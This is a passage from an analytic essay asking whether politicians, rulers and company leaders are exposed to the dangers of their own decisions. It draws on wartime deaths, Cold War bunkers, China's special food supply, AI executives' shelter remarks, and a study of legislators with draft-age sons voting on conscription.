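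There is less evidence about legislators. In February 2021, Ron Wright of Texas became the first sitting member of the US Congress to die after catching Covid-19, but he was also being treated for lung cancer. France held local elections in March 2020, as the epidemic was starting to spread. *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run* (Clarke, Tran-Duy and colleagues, 2022) cites research on those elections that found no excess deaths among politicians.

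### Legislators who went to war

War has killed sitting legislators in much larger numbers. About twenty members of the British House of Commons died on military service in each of the two world wars. The chamber had 670 members in 1914 and 615 in 1939, so about 3% died in each war, or roughly 0.5% to 0.7% a year. Lord Kitchener, who sat in the House of Lords and ran the War Office, drowned in June 1916 when his ship struck a German mine. His death is closer to direct harm than to retaliation, because the mine was not meant for him in particular.

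More than 200 MPs served in the First World War, and somewhat under one in ten of them died. About one in eight of all British soldiers died, and the rate was higher among officers, which most of these MPs were. Many of the MPs were in their forties or older, which may have kept them away from the worst of the fighting.

These men, however, were in danger because they enlisted, not because of how they voted. Parliament approved funding for the war in August 1914, and a member who supported it but stayed at home was in little more danger than one who opposed it. Edward Baker of Oregon, who died in 1861, is the only sitting US senator to have died in battle.

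### How long do politicians live?

Politicians tend to live longer than their voters, which suggests that policies do not often kill the people who make them. Clarke and colleagues followed 57,561 national politicians in 11 rich countries, in some cases from the early nineteenth century, and compared the number who died each year with the number expected among people of the same age, sex and country. In the most recent years, politicians in Switzerland died at 0.84 times the expected rate, those in the United States at 0.56 times and those in Italy at 0.45 times. Around 1900, politicians had little or no survival advantage, and in Canada and the Netherlands they died at a slightly higher rate than expected.

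This comparison cannot rule out direct harm. It covers deaths from all causes over an average of 46 years after a politician was first elected, and many politicians spent most of those years out of office. Clarke and colleagues suggest that politicians may have quit smoking and started taking drugs for high blood pressure earlier than other people. Advantages this large could easily hide a few deaths caused by policy.

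Heads of government seem to fare worse when compared with people more like themselves. Olenski, Abola and Jena (2015), in *Do heads of government age more quickly?*, compared 279 elected leaders in 17 countries with 261 runners-up who never held the office. After adjustment for age, the winners lived 2.7 fewer years and had a 23% higher risk of death. In Harvard Medical School's *Election Risk*, Jena suggests that the stress of governing is responsible. If he is right, the job shortens leaders' lives whatever policies they choose. But in an analysis of close US elections cited by Clarke and colleagues, winners lived about a year longer than losers, so it is unclear whether holding office shortens or lengthens politicians' lives in general.

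Violent death was once much more common among rulers. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* covers 673 rulers who lived to at least 40, the earliest born in the thirteenth century, and classes 91 of their deaths, about one in seven, as non-natural. A non-natural death could be a murder, an execution or a fall from a horse, so direct harm can account for only some of the 91. The count probably also misses some violent deaths, because it excludes rulers who died before 40.

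### A rough yearly figure

Adding up three sources of danger still gives a rough estimate of a modern minister's yearly risk in peacetime. All three figures are based on guesses, and the estimate excludes assassination.

- Everyday hazards, such as polluted air or unsafe roads. Suppose that a policy raises the national death rate by 1%, which in the United States would mean about 30,000 extra deaths a year. Roughly one man in a hundred dies in the year after his sixtieth birthday. If a politician of that age dies at 0.56 times the usual rate, and the policy raises his risk by the same 1%, it adds about 1 in 18,000.
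- Epidemics. In the first year of Covid-19, between 0.17% and 0.60% of people like ministers died of the disease, depending on whether one uses the general population or the ministers themselves. If better policy could have prevented half of these deaths, bad policy cost a minister between 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 330 that year. With one such pandemic every fifty years, this averages out at between 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 17,000 a year.
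- Accidents with projects that ministers have promoted. The count by Falisse and colleagues implies that the world has about 4,000 national ministers and heads of state. If one of them dies in such an accident every five years, the risk is 1 in 20,000.

The total risk is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, but it could be several times higher or ten times lower, and the first item assumes an unusually harmful policy. As a check, Falisse and colleagues report that in 2010–2016 about 0.24% of ministers died during a year in which they held office. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean that their government's own policies caused about one in 24 of those deaths, which if anything seems high. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the risk is equivalent to losing $1,000 a year, and any one minister's decision affects only part of that. The risk may rise above 1 in 1,000 for a year or so during a severe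 epidemic, and it was more than 1 in 200 for British MPs in the world wars.

Calculating the rate from the famous accidents gives a much higher figure, because it includes only countries where those accidents happened and leaves out all the governments that never lost a minister this way. Britain and the United States have had about 6,000 cabinet-years between them since 1830 (one cabinet-year is one person in the cabinet for one year). The deaths of Upshur, Gilmer and Thomson make the rate one per 2,000 cabinet-years.

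It also leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong. In November 1929 the Air Ministry entertained about 100 MPs aboard R101 to win support for airships. The ship's first officer wrote in his diary that the crew had removed the emergency rations and parachutes so that the ship had enough lift to carry them. If the ship had caught fire, the event would be a famous disaster. Because nobody was hurt, it is recorded mainly in an unpublished diary.

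Other deaths go uncounted. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and its citizens did not learn the truth until 1989. If a minister weakens air pollution rules and dies of heart disease twenty years later, no one will attribute the death to the policy, even if the pollution contributed. Such deaths could outnumber the dramatic ones.

The famous cases are also a poor guide to whether fear makes officials careful, because the people who died were mostly those who were not deterred by fear. A minister who was afraid to fly in an airship could delay the flight, demand more trials or stay at home, and he would probably survive and never become a famous case.

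## What shields officials from the consequences?

Most officials are already protected from most of their policies by their income, age, address or legal status. They don't have to decide to avoid the danger, as a minister afraid of the airship R101 had to decide not to board it.

The senator's Δp, the amount by which a policy raises her chance of death, is the increase in the chance of a disaster multiplied by the chance that the disaster would kill her. Insulation lowers only the second number. Suppose that licensing a chemical plant raises the chance of a lethal leak by 2 percentage points, and that a leak would kill one in ten of the people living nearby. A neighbour's Δp is then 0.2 percentage points, which is equivalent to losing $20,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. A senator who voted for the licence but lives 500 miles away has a Δp of zero.

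An official's vote depends on the protection she believes she has. She might vote more boldly because she trusts a shelter that wouldn't save her, while a shelter she doesn't know about can't make her bolder, even if it might save her life.

### What money and rank can buy

Bodyguards, armoured cars and high walls protect an official mainly from retaliation. They don't protect against a virus or polluted air, and they can fail even against retaliation, as they did when Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in a guarded compound.

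Good medical care lowers officials' chance of dying from almost any illness or injury, but only if they can reach it. Travel restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic may have kept African ministers from the foreign clinics they usually used. As long as they could fly abroad for treatment, they had little selfish reason to improve the hospitals at home. Nobody knows whether they would have spent more on those hospitals if they had been unable to go elsewhere.

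Chinese officials have had a food supply separate from the public's, known as tegong or "special supply". *In China, what you eat tells who you are* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) describes a farm near Beijing, behind a spiked fence, that grew organic vegetables for customs officials and sold nothing to the public. The system dates from the early years of Communist rule, when leaders worried about shortages and poisoners. Soviet advisers helped set up a department to procure and inspect the leaders' food, and lower officials received rations according to 25 grades of rank.

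By 2011 the main worry was contamination. In 2008, milk containing melamine, an industrial chemical that lets watered-down milk pass protein tests, had killed six babies and made 300,000 people ill. One organic dairy sold about two-thirds of its output to officials, state companies, embassies and international schools. The Taipei Times (2008) reported on a supply centre for serving and retired officials of vice-minister rank or higher, which accepted only organic food of international standard.

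Gao Zhiyong, who had worked for a state food company and written a book on the subject, told the Los Angeles Times that officials didn't really care what ordinary people ate, because they and their families had a special supply. The arrangement suggests they knew about the danger. But Gao did not compare them with officials who had to shop in ordinary markets, so his account doesn't show that the special supply made them care less. Public anger can also push officials to act when they are personally safe. China passed a new food safety law in 2009, the year after the milk scandal, while the special supply continued.

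Secrecy about the customs farm may have done more harm than the private supply of vegetables itself. After a Chinese newspaper exposed the farm, the Central Propaganda Department banned further reporting on the subject. Officials with a private source of safe food have a reason to hide it, and hiding it also hides a sign that the public's food is unsafe.

### Exemption, distance and delay

Legal exemptions can protect officials only from dangers that the state assigns, such as military service, and not from dangers such as an epidemic. When the United States introduced conscription in 1917, the law exempted members of Congress and many other officials. The first draft covered men aged 21 to 30, and the Constitution requires senators to be at least 30, so nearly all senators were already too old to be drafted. The exemption therefore mattered only to a few young congressmen, and it did not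 cover members' sons.

Distance can protect officials without expense or planning. A government that fights overseas or puts its chemical plants far from the capital keeps its ministers away from the danger, whatever its reasons. Distance also makes a danger harder to notice, as it did for the Seattle executives whose company had a weed problem in Montana. It offers much less protection from a contagious disease. In a nuclear war, officials' location puts them at greater risk, because they live in the capital, which an enemy has more reason to attack than almost anywhere else.

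Delay protects older officials in particular. Suppose a 60-year-old minister permits a material that kills 1 in 1,000 people thirty years after they are exposed to it. Only about one in five men who reach 60 live to 90, so the minister's own risk is about 1 in 5,000, and he would lose only a few years of life. His 20-year-old daughter's risk is close to the full 1 in 1,000. He may care a great deal about her risk, but if he does not, it is hard to make him care. Laws that take away officials' other protections, such as special food or exemption from the draft, would not remove the protection his age gives him.

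### The bunkers built for Washington

During the Cold War, American officials drew up elaborate plans for "continuity of government", meaning that some lawful authority would keep functioning after a nuclear attack. Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints* describes a helicopter unit that, from the mid-1950s, posed as an ordinary rescue squadron while waiting outside the blast range of an attack on Washington. Its real job was to lift President Eisenhower off the White House lawn. If the bombs fell first, the crews were to break into the bunker beneath the White House with crowbars and torches and get him out. They carried radiation suits for him and his family.

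His destination might have been Mount Weather, a bunker for several thousand people inside a Virginia mountain. It had a hospital, a crematorium, a television studio and a steel gate six feet thick. Only the president, cabinet secretaries and Supreme Court justices had private rooms. Congress had a separate shelter beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, with room for more than 1,100 evacuees, according to the Orlando Sentinel's *Bunker spills secrets to public*. These were the best-known parts of a network of nearly 100 bunkers, which the journalist Garrett Graff describes in *Raven Rock*.

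Time reported that only half a dozen members of Congress knew about the Greenbrier bunker. It might have protected the others in a war, but it cannot have affected how they voted on nuclear weapons.

The plans left out most officials' families. Graff told BackStory's *Hunker down in the Bunker* that planners noticed the problem in the first evacuation drill, in 1954, when the cabinet went to Mount Weather and their wives stayed home. Mount Weather's first director later said he would have given a shoot-to-kill order to keep out anyone not on the list, including officials' relatives. Even a perfect shelter would therefore have protected only a quarter of what the senator stood to lose, because she values her husband and each of her two children as highly as herself.

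Planners feared that the bunker's own staff would stay away for the same reason. During the major blackout of November 1965, which the director thought a nuclear strike might have caused, more than 80% of them reported when called, though they may not have shared his suspicion.

The public got much less protection. By the 1970s the government was increasingly considering "crisis relocation", moving people from cities to rural areas, which required several days' warning. The Center for Defense Information's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) put the number of people to be moved at 150 million and noted that large cities would need at least a week.

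If the attack came as a surprise, officials would not have had several days either. A 1962 Pentagon study of where the dozen people in line to succeed the president spent their days and nights found that all of them were often well within the area that an attack on Washington would destroy. The largest weapon it considered would have brought down a helicopter anywhere within 50 miles of the White House. In a June 1977 drill, a stand-in for the attorney general took eight minutes to get from the office into the air, and the official in charge of the programme doubted that the helicopter would have survived.

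*Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) cites analyses that put the worst-case warning time at seven minutes. An advisory board told the Pentagon in 1978 that a president in Washington could command the forces until he died or try to escape, "but not both".

Officials who reached a bunker might still have died in a Soviet nuclear attack. The National Security Council's *Soviet Nuclear Threat to U.S. Leadership*, written around 1980, noted that the locations of the main relocation sites were public knowledge and assumed that the Soviet Union would use as many weapons as it needed to destroy them. In comparing alternatives, it rated an official's chance of survival as low to moderate if he stayed at one specially prepared site, and as high if he kept moving between places such as motels and schools.

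If a crisis had built up over several days, very roughly 5,000 people, or about one in 36,000 Americans in 1960, could have taken shelter in the bunkers at Mount Weather and the Greenbrier. Most of them would have died if the Soviet Union had then hit both sites. In a surprise attack, hardly anyone in Washington would have reached either bunker, since the Greenbrier is about 250 miles away. The surviving leaders would mainly have been those who were already out of town.

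The plans were better suited to preserving the office of president than to saving the person who held it. With a dozen or more successors spread over several sites, there was a fair chance that at least one would survive, even if each would probably die. Because officials started out in the most dangerous city in the country, a senator with a reserved bunk may still have been in more danger than a farmer in eastern Oregon with no shelter.

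### Does protection make leaders reckless?

A bunker could change a president's incentives by creating moral hazard. A president who is sure that his bunker will work has less to lose personally if a confrontation with the Soviet Union ends in nuclear war, so a smaller political gain is enough to tempt him into the confrontation.

Cold War writers who argued that protection could make war more likely were usually writing about whole countries. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* warned that if the Soviet Union could protect itself much better than the United States could, Soviet leaders might conclude that they could strike and survive retaliation. Heritage wanted America to build more shelters to restore the balance. The Center for Defense Information feared that preparations to survive would alarm the other side and make war more likely, whichever country made them.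 Neither offered evidence that protection had changed what any leader did.

The closest thing to evidence is an intelligence judgement that the Soviet Union had blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders, virtually everyone in authority at every level. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, then on the National Security Council staff, summarised the judgement for the White House (Huntington (1977), in *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense*). Analysts estimated that an American attack on economic targets would kill 50 to 70 million people if the Soviet Union had less than two hours to prepare, and 5 to 10 million if it had more than a week.

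They nevertheless concluded that these defences would not "embolden" the Soviet leaders to risk a nuclear attack, because the leaders could not be confident that the defences would work. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the uncertainty that anyone in the leaders' position would face, not from anything the leaders had done. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, outsiders did not know how effective the Soviet leaders thought their civil defence was.

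American leaders do not seem to have trusted their shelters much. Eisenhower warned his cabinet that in a real attack they would be working with people who were "nuts", and asked who was going to bury the dead. A White House memo recording his views compared a government that survived to a one-eyed man in the land of the blind. Bernard Gallagher, who ran Mount Weather for 25 years, thought a full-scale attack would put the country back in the Stone Age. A leader who expects this has strong reasons to avoid war even if his bunker is perfect, because there would be no country worth governing when he came out.

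Some planners thought that protection would make leaders more careful. A president who receives a warning of attack may have only minutes to act, and the warning may be false. If he waits and the attack is real, he may die before he can order retaliation, but if he launches on a false warning, he starts the war himself. A panel advising the Pentagon concluded in 1970 that a president might not be able to confirm an attack until nuclear weapons had exploded. An unprotected president in Washington would probably be dead by then, while a protected one could wait to see whether any weapons exploded before deciding whether to launch.

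Atomic Skies (2012) describes the most ambitious proposal of this kind, a command centre 3,500 feet below Washington that the government never built. It was designed to survive several direct hits from 300-megaton weapons, so that the president and his advisers inside could assess the situation, talk to allies and then decide how to respond.

This argument is sound, but it does not depend on the president's own survival. He can wait if he knows that somebody will be able to retaliate, even if that is a successor in a motel with a working radio. The Soviet Union was just as worried about losing its leaders, and it built what Burr describes as a system resembling a doomsday machine to preserve its ability to retaliate. In principle, that system could also have let a Soviet leader wait out a false alarm, though he would still have expected to die if the alarm was real.

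The two arguments are compatible because they concern different moments. A bunker could make a president more willing to enter a crisis but less likely to launch on a false warning during it. The net effect on the risk of war depends on which effect is larger, but nobody seems to have tested either against leaders' actual decisions. Such a test would be difficult because both superpowers protected their leaders for most of the Cold War and neither fought a nuclear war. Mount Weather did not go on alert during the Cuban missile crisis, although its staff watched events closely. Moving leaders to shelters during a crisis is also risky, because the other side may take it as a sign that an attack is coming.

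### The shelters of AI company leaders

Company leaders are not public officials, but some have talked about protecting themselves from disasters, including ones their own technology might cause. The best-known remarks are Sam Altman's, from an October 2016 New Yorker profile. Altman was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator and had co-founded OpenAI the year before.

SFist (2016) quotes Sam Altman telling people from a start-up how his friends talk about the end of the world when they get drunk. Their favourite scenarios were a lethal synthetic virus, an AI that attacks people, and nuclear war between nations over scarce resources. He said he tried not to think about it too much, but that he had "guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water", Israeli gas masks and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". His backup plan in a pandemic was to fly with the investor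 Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand. Fortune (2023) quotes the list in the same words.

The quotation is genuine, but Altman was not describing a shelter from AI in particular. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and the New Zealand plan was for a pandemic. He also played the matter down in an email to Business Insider, writing of "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for", meaning a very unlikely but very bad outcome.

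According to Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, mentioned a bunker at a 2023 meeting with new researchers. He began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what he meant. Sutskever replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He added that going into the bunker would be optional. Slashdot reproduces the passage from an extract in The Atlantic.

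Hao heard about the exchange from a researcher who was there, unnamed in the passage, and two other people told her that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment and got no reply. There is no public evidence that OpenAI built one. In Hao's paraphrase, the reason for the bunker was that governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology and the scientists working on it would need protection. Sutskever may have been half joking, but people who heard the idea repeatedly took it seriously enough to tell a reporter.

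A bunker might stop kidnappers or a mob for a while. It would be much less useful against a government, which could surround it, cut off the power and seize the data centres that the scientists needed for their work. It would probably be useless against an AI that was trying to kill everyone. Shelters protect people until a danger fades, as fallout and epidemics do, but an AI that had taken control of the world outside would still be a threat when the food ran out.

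A company leader may still sensibly buy a shelter, because AI could also kill him indirectly. Suppose that releasing a system adds 5 percentage points to his risk of death, 4 from the AI itself and 1 from wars or disorder that might follow. A shelter that halves only the second risk lowers the total to 4.5 points. If he values his life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $50,000 to him. If he values it at $1 billion, as a very rich person might, it is worth $5 million. He would still bear nine-tenths of the added risk, so the shelter should hardly change his decision about the release.

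If he mistakenly thinks the bunker halves both risks, he will act as though the release added only 2.5 points. His personal reason to delay will then be half as strong as it should be, though he is almost as likely to die as he would be without the bunker. Neither Altman's remarks nor Sutskever's show that he made this mistake. But an employee who hears that there will be a bunker before the release is being told that the release may be dangerous and that she will have somewhere to go. Having somewhere to go could make the danger easier to accept.

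## Do people decide differently when their own families are exposed?

Officials often find it harder to protect their families than themselves. The evacuation plans for Washington left out most wives and children, and the 1917 conscription law exempted members of Congress but not their sons. During the House debate on that law, Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed making members liable for the draft too, and said that several of them were fit to serve at the front. Frank Clark of Florida agreed, saying it would be cowardly for members to vote for a war and leave boys to fight it "while our precious hides are exempt". The House rejected the amendment 130 to 86.

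Many members still had a personal stake in the draft because they had draft-age sons. Representative Edward Pou's son died serving in France during the First World War, and Representative John Murdock's son was killed in action in 1943. Members with only daughters of that age had less to fear. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk and colleagues compared how the two groups voted.

### Sons and daughters in Congress

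McGuirk and colleagues collected 248 roll-call votes on conscription from 1917 to 1974, covering both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They used newspaper reports from the time to work out which side of each vote favoured the draft, because a proposal's wording could be misleading. For example, isolationists backed a 1917 proposal to let the president conscript 500,000 men if he could not find enough volunteers within 90 days, because the main bill provided for conscription without calling for volunteers first. The pro-draft side was clear in 140 votes, in which 2,287 legislators voted. The researchers gathered details of these legislators' 5,737 children from census records, obituaries and other sources.

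The comparison works because a child's sex is close to random. McGuirk told Tufts Now that it was "like we were doing a clinical trial". Suppose one congressman has a 20-year-old son and an 8-year-old daughter, and another has a 20-year-old daughter and an 8-year-old son. Both have one son and one daughter, so a general effect of raising boys or girls cannot explain a difference in their votes.

Legislators voted for conscription 58% of the time on average. Having a draft-age son lowered their support by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Belonging to the president's party raised it by about 11 points, so a son mattered nearly as much as party loyalty. The Intercept (2017), reporting on an early draft of the paper, gave the effect as 10 to 17 percent. This is probably about the same size, since 7 to 11 points is 12 to 19 percent of 58%.

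These estimates come from 103 of the 140 votes. The other 37 concerned the age limits, whose effect on a family is harder to work out. Raising the upper limit from 30 to 35 puts a 32-year-old in danger, but it may make a 22-year-old safer because the army has more men to choose from. McGuirk and colleagues therefore left out legislators whose sons were liable whether or not the limits changed. Among the rest, having a son at risk from the change lowered support by 8 to 11 points.

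They also compared legislators whose only son was just below the upper age limit with those whose only son had just passed it. Support for conscription was 18.8 percentage points higher among those whose son had passed the limit. The estimate is imprecise, and anything from about 3 to 34 points would fit the data. The same test on legislators with only one daughter showed almost no change. Some versions of the daughter test show a rise of 8 to 10 points, but chance could explain it.

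One weakness of the comparison between sons and daughters is that most of the effect comes from boys who were still too young to be drafted. McGuirk and colleagues counted sons up to four years below the minimum age as draft-age, since the war might last until they were old enough. The fathers of these younger boys were 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to support conscription than the fathers of girls the same age. Among legislators whose child was already old enough, the gap was only 2 to 5 points, which could be chance.

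Sons-in-law may explain the smaller gap, since a 22-year-old daughter is much more likely than a 15-year-old to have a husband the army can draft. Consistent with this, legislators with daughters but no sons backed conscription in 61% of votes when a daughter was of draft age and in 67% when none was, although nobody has data on the sons-in-law. The test at the upper age limit avoids this problem because it does not use daughters as the comparison.

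On votes unrelated to the draft, having a draft-age son made almost no difference to how often a legislator sided with well-known hawks. The estimates are all within about 2 points of zero, so the fathers do not seem to have become more dovish in general. A father can make his son safer by leaving the fighting to volunteers, without opposing war. The evidence is not conclusive, because the test includes every vote on which known hawks and doves disagreed, whatever the subject, and an effect on votes about war could be hidden among hundreds of others.

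McGuirk and colleagues conclude that politicians who do not bear the costs of conflict are more likely to support it. This goes somewhat further than their results, since most of the votes were about who would fight in wars that had already started. They estimate that 30 of the 88 votes won by the side favouring conscription would have gone the other way if every member had had a draft-age son, including a 1971 Senate vote on a proposal to withdraw from southeast Asia. They got this figure by counting the votes on which most members with draft-age sons opposed the winning side. But on an average vote only 37% of members had such a son, and the majority view in so small a group can easily differ from that of the whole chamber by chance.

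### Self-interest or learning?

A father who is worried about his son may read more about the war and come to oppose the draft on principle. His vote would then reflect better information about how conscription harms everyone. To test this, McGuirk and colleagues looked at whether legislators' votes changed when their youngest son became too old for the draft. A father who had changed his mind because of what he learned should have gone on opposing conscription, since he would still know it.

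Legislators' support for conscription recovered once their sons were too old to be drafted. A legislator was 12.7 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription one year after his son passed the age limit than one year before. Support had not been rising in the years before the son passed the limit. McGuirk argued in Tufts Now that a politician's ideology was unlikely to change in so short a time, but his personal stake in the draft certainly did.

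However, the 12.7-point rise comes from one of the years with the largest increases. With the fullest controls, the rise was 2 points in the year the son reached the limit, 12.5 a year later, 3.5 the year after that, 12 in the third year, and less from then on. The average is about 7 points, which is borderline statistically significant. The pattern supports self-interest as an explanation, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

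The test rules out lasting knowledge as the explanation more convincingly than it rules out temporary attention. While his son is liable for the draft, a legislator may read the casualty lists and think about other people's sons. Later he may remember the facts but stop dwelling on them. For a similar reason, Madison wanted taxes that people would feel. If attention is the explanation, exposure helps a legislator notice harm to the public, which is more useful than making him protect his own family, but the benefit lasts only as long as the exposure.

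### Why would one vote matter?

A draft-age man faced a real but fairly small risk of being drafted and dying in battle. One can estimate this risk from the totals McGuirk and colleagues give for each war, by multiplying the share of registered men who were drafted by the share of service members who died in battle.

| War | Share of registered men drafted | Share of service members who died in battle | Registered man's risk | Cost at $10 million a life | Cost if π is 1/1,000 |
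|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 11.7% | 1.1% | 1 in 760 | $13,000 | $13 |
| Second World War | 22.5% | 1.8% | 1 in 250 | $41,000 | $41 |
| Korea | 11.6% | 0.6% | 1 in 1,500 | $6,800 | $7 |
| Vietnam | 6.9% | 0.5% | 1 in 2,700 | $3,700 | $4 |

These figures are based on the assumption that draftees died at the same rate as other servicemen. They exclude injuries, as well as deaths from disease and accidents, which killed more American servicemen than combat did in the First World War. On the other hand, legislators' sons could often avoid the fighting. McGuirk and colleagues cite estimates that only about a quarter of eligible men from privileged groups served during the Vietnam War, and that only 26 legislators' sons did.

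The last column is hard to reconcile with the results. In the incentive model, the danger to the son affects his father's incentives only if the father's vote is decisive, so avoiding that danger should have been worth between $4 and $41 to the father. Most votes would have changed only part of the danger, so even this range is too high for them.

An example with an invented range of motives shows how large the discrepancy is. If legislators' other motives ranged evenly from $50,000 in favour of conscription to $50,000 against it, an extra cost of $13 would change about one vote in 8,000. To change nine votes in a hundred, having a son would have to count for $9,000. That is close to the $13,000 that the danger in the First World War would have cost a father who decided the matter alone, so in this example fathers voted almost as if the decision were theirs alone.

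Emotion is probably the best explanation. A father may find it painful to vote for sending his son to war, whether or not the measure passes, and his son and wife can find out how he voted. Both pressures come from the position he takes, as the rewards from voters and donors do, so they are not reduced by π, the chance that his vote decides the outcome. One vote may change the outcome as little as the model implies, but the danger to his son may also affect his vote in ways that don't depend on the outcome.

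Fear of looking like a hypocrite could lead a father in the legislature to vote either for or against the draft. If he votes for it and then finds his son a safe posting, he invites contempt, which he can avoid by voting no. During the Vietnam War, many people resented privileged families for avoiding service. John Fogerty later wrote that his song "Fortunate Son" was partly inspired by President Nixon's daughter and her husband, President Eisenhower's grandson. But voting no can also make a father look as though he is protecting his own family, and voting yes lets him say that he is sharing the sacrifice. If fathers had worried mainly about seeming to protect their families, they might have supported the draft more than other legislators did.

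A legislator can also influence colleagues, which makes him more likely to decide the result than his single vote suggests. If his influence made him ten times as likely to do so, the danger to his son would count for about $130 in the First World War, still far less than $9,000. Some fathers may have greatly overestimated the danger, but that isn't enough by itself either. Even a father who thought his son had a one in ten chance of dying would put the cost at only $1,000 if π was 1/1,000.

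### Did it make them better representatives?

In the First World War, legislators with draft-age sons were about 28 percentage points less likely to win their next election than comparable legislators. They were 8 points less likely in the Second World War and 3 points more likely during the Cold War, but both of these differences could be due to chance. McGuirk and colleagues think conscription was popular in 1917 and unpopular by the Vietnam War. If so, wanting to protect their sons from the draft would have put legislators at odds with their voters in 1917 and brought them closer to their voters by the Vietnam War.

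The evidence that the draft was popular in 1917 is thin. There were no opinion polls, so McGuirk and colleagues looked at whether senators facing re-election were more likely to support it. They seem to have been, by 2 to 8 points on the main measure, but the difference could be due to chance. Historians' accounts of the government's propaganda and censorship provide some more evidence that the draft was popular.

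The 28-point fall in re-election also looks too large. If having a son changed one vote in ten, and every father who changed his vote lost his seat, re-election would fall by only about 10 points. The fall could be larger if different fathers changed sides on different votes, but with only 229 legislators, chance has probably exaggerated the effect.

A selfish father would have lost more than he gained even if the electoral penalty had been much smaller. If re-election was worth $500,000 to him, a three-percentage-point drop in his chance of winning would have cost him $15,000. That is more than the value of the entire risk to his son in the First World War, at $10 million a life. He may not have foreseen the penalty, or he may have cared far more about his son than the formula assumes.

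Voters who have heard mostly propaganda can misjudge a war, so the fathers may have been right about the draft even though they lost votes. It is also unclear which legislators' private interests were closest to the country's. Members with draft-age sons bore more of the burden of conscription than the average voter, and members with no children of that age bore less. McGuirk and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which group represented its constituents better.

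### Other studies of family ties

Washington's *Female Socialization* (2008) used legislators' children as a natural experiment. Among members of Congress with the same number of children, those with more daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights, across the four congresses from 1997 to 2004. Washington suspected that legislators think about how their votes will affect people they know, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008).

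Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, extended the test to 20 congresses, starting in 1981. For the years Washington studied, they confirmed her result. Each daughter raised a member's score on women's issues by 5.6 points out of 100, compared with a gap of 65 points between the parties. Over the whole period, the estimated effect was only 1.9 points, and the true effect could be zero. The legislators who served in Washington's four congresses showed the effect throughout their careers, but other legislators did not. Green and colleagues attribute her finding to chance. They add that natural experiments tend to get attention only when their results are striking, so striking results will often fail to replicate.

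The same caution applies to the conscription study, which also relies on whether legislators happen to have sons or daughters. Its evidence is stronger in some ways, because the effect appears in both world wars and the Cold War, fades once the son is too old to be drafted, and is absent from unrelated votes. But researchers can't test it on a later American draft, because the United States ended conscription in 1973. Legislators in countries that still conscript young men would provide a good test.

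Family ties may also have affected monarchs. Benzell and Cooke (2018), in *A Network of Thrones*, studied Christian rulers in Europe from 1495 to 1918. A simple comparison shows no consistent link between living family ties and war, but rulers often arranged marriages with their enemies to make peace, which could hide any effect the ties had in preventing war. Benzell and Cooke therefore studied what happened after a relative who connected two rulers died of a cause unrelated to politics. They estimate that when two rulers' only tie was a marriage between their children, losing that tie raised the probability of war by 9.2 percentage points. The deaths of close relatives who did not connect the two rulers had no such effect, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

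Benzell and Cooke think these marriages worked mainly by making it easier to negotiate, rather than by giving a king a personal stake in peace. A princess at a foreign court could carry messages and report what she heard. The American Economic Association notes in its summary that she could also serve as a hostage, the only one of these roles in which her own safety would have restrained her father. Family ties could also spread wars. When Frederick V accepted the Bohemian crown in 1619, his relatives included the rulers of England, Denmark and Brandenburg, and all three countries eventually joined the Thirty Years' War. Rulers who shared a grandparent may even have fought more often, perhaps because they had claims to the same thrones.

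A study of doctors compares choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else more directly. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) randomly assigned American primary care doctors either to imagine being a patient with a dangerous illness or to advise one. The doctors chose between two treatments, one of which offered a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. They were more likely to choose the treatment with a higher risk of death but fewer complications for themselves than to recommend it to a patient (MJA InSight+, 2011).

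The doctors faced no real danger, and those who imagined advising a patient may also have imagined being blamed if the patient died. Still, the result contradicts the idea that a personal stake always makes people more careful about death. The father of a draft-age son bears the danger of conscription, while most of any benefit goes to the country. A doctor who imagines being the patient, however, expects both the benefit of the treatment and its side effects. Officials who must live with the burdens of a precaution, such as keeping their own children home from school during an epidemic, may therefore choose less protection than they would for other people.

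### Is a child's life a good substitute for one's own?

Members of Congress may care more about a risk to their sons than about an equal risk to themselves. Those in the conscription study were about 55 years old on average. Jones values a life by the years it has left, which puts the life of a 55-year-old with 25 years left at $6.25 million and that of a 20-year-old with 55 years left at $13.75 million. A father who valued each year of his son's life as highly as a year of his own would give about twice as much weight to the son's risk.

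Pride may widen the difference between how people respond to risks to their children and to themselves. A person can show courage by accepting danger, as Marshal Nedelin could by sitting beside a faulty missile, but not by exposing a son to it. A risk to legislators themselves might therefore have changed fewer votes than an equal risk to their sons. Stephens's amendment would have produced some direct evidence on this if it had passed.

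Conscription also makes it unusually easy to trace the danger to a vote. A draft law applies to a specific age group, and a legislator knows whether his son is in it. A legislator who weakens a clean-air law may endanger his children too, but he gets no notice that they are at risk, and if one of them falls ill decades later, he will probably never connect the illness with his vote.

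## Does the threat of being killed for a decision improve it?

The fathers in Congress feared that the draft would kill their sons. Rulers have more often had to fear that rivals, assassins or foreign armies would kill them over a decision. Heads of government die this way far more often than from the effects of their own policies, and political scientists have much better records of these killings.

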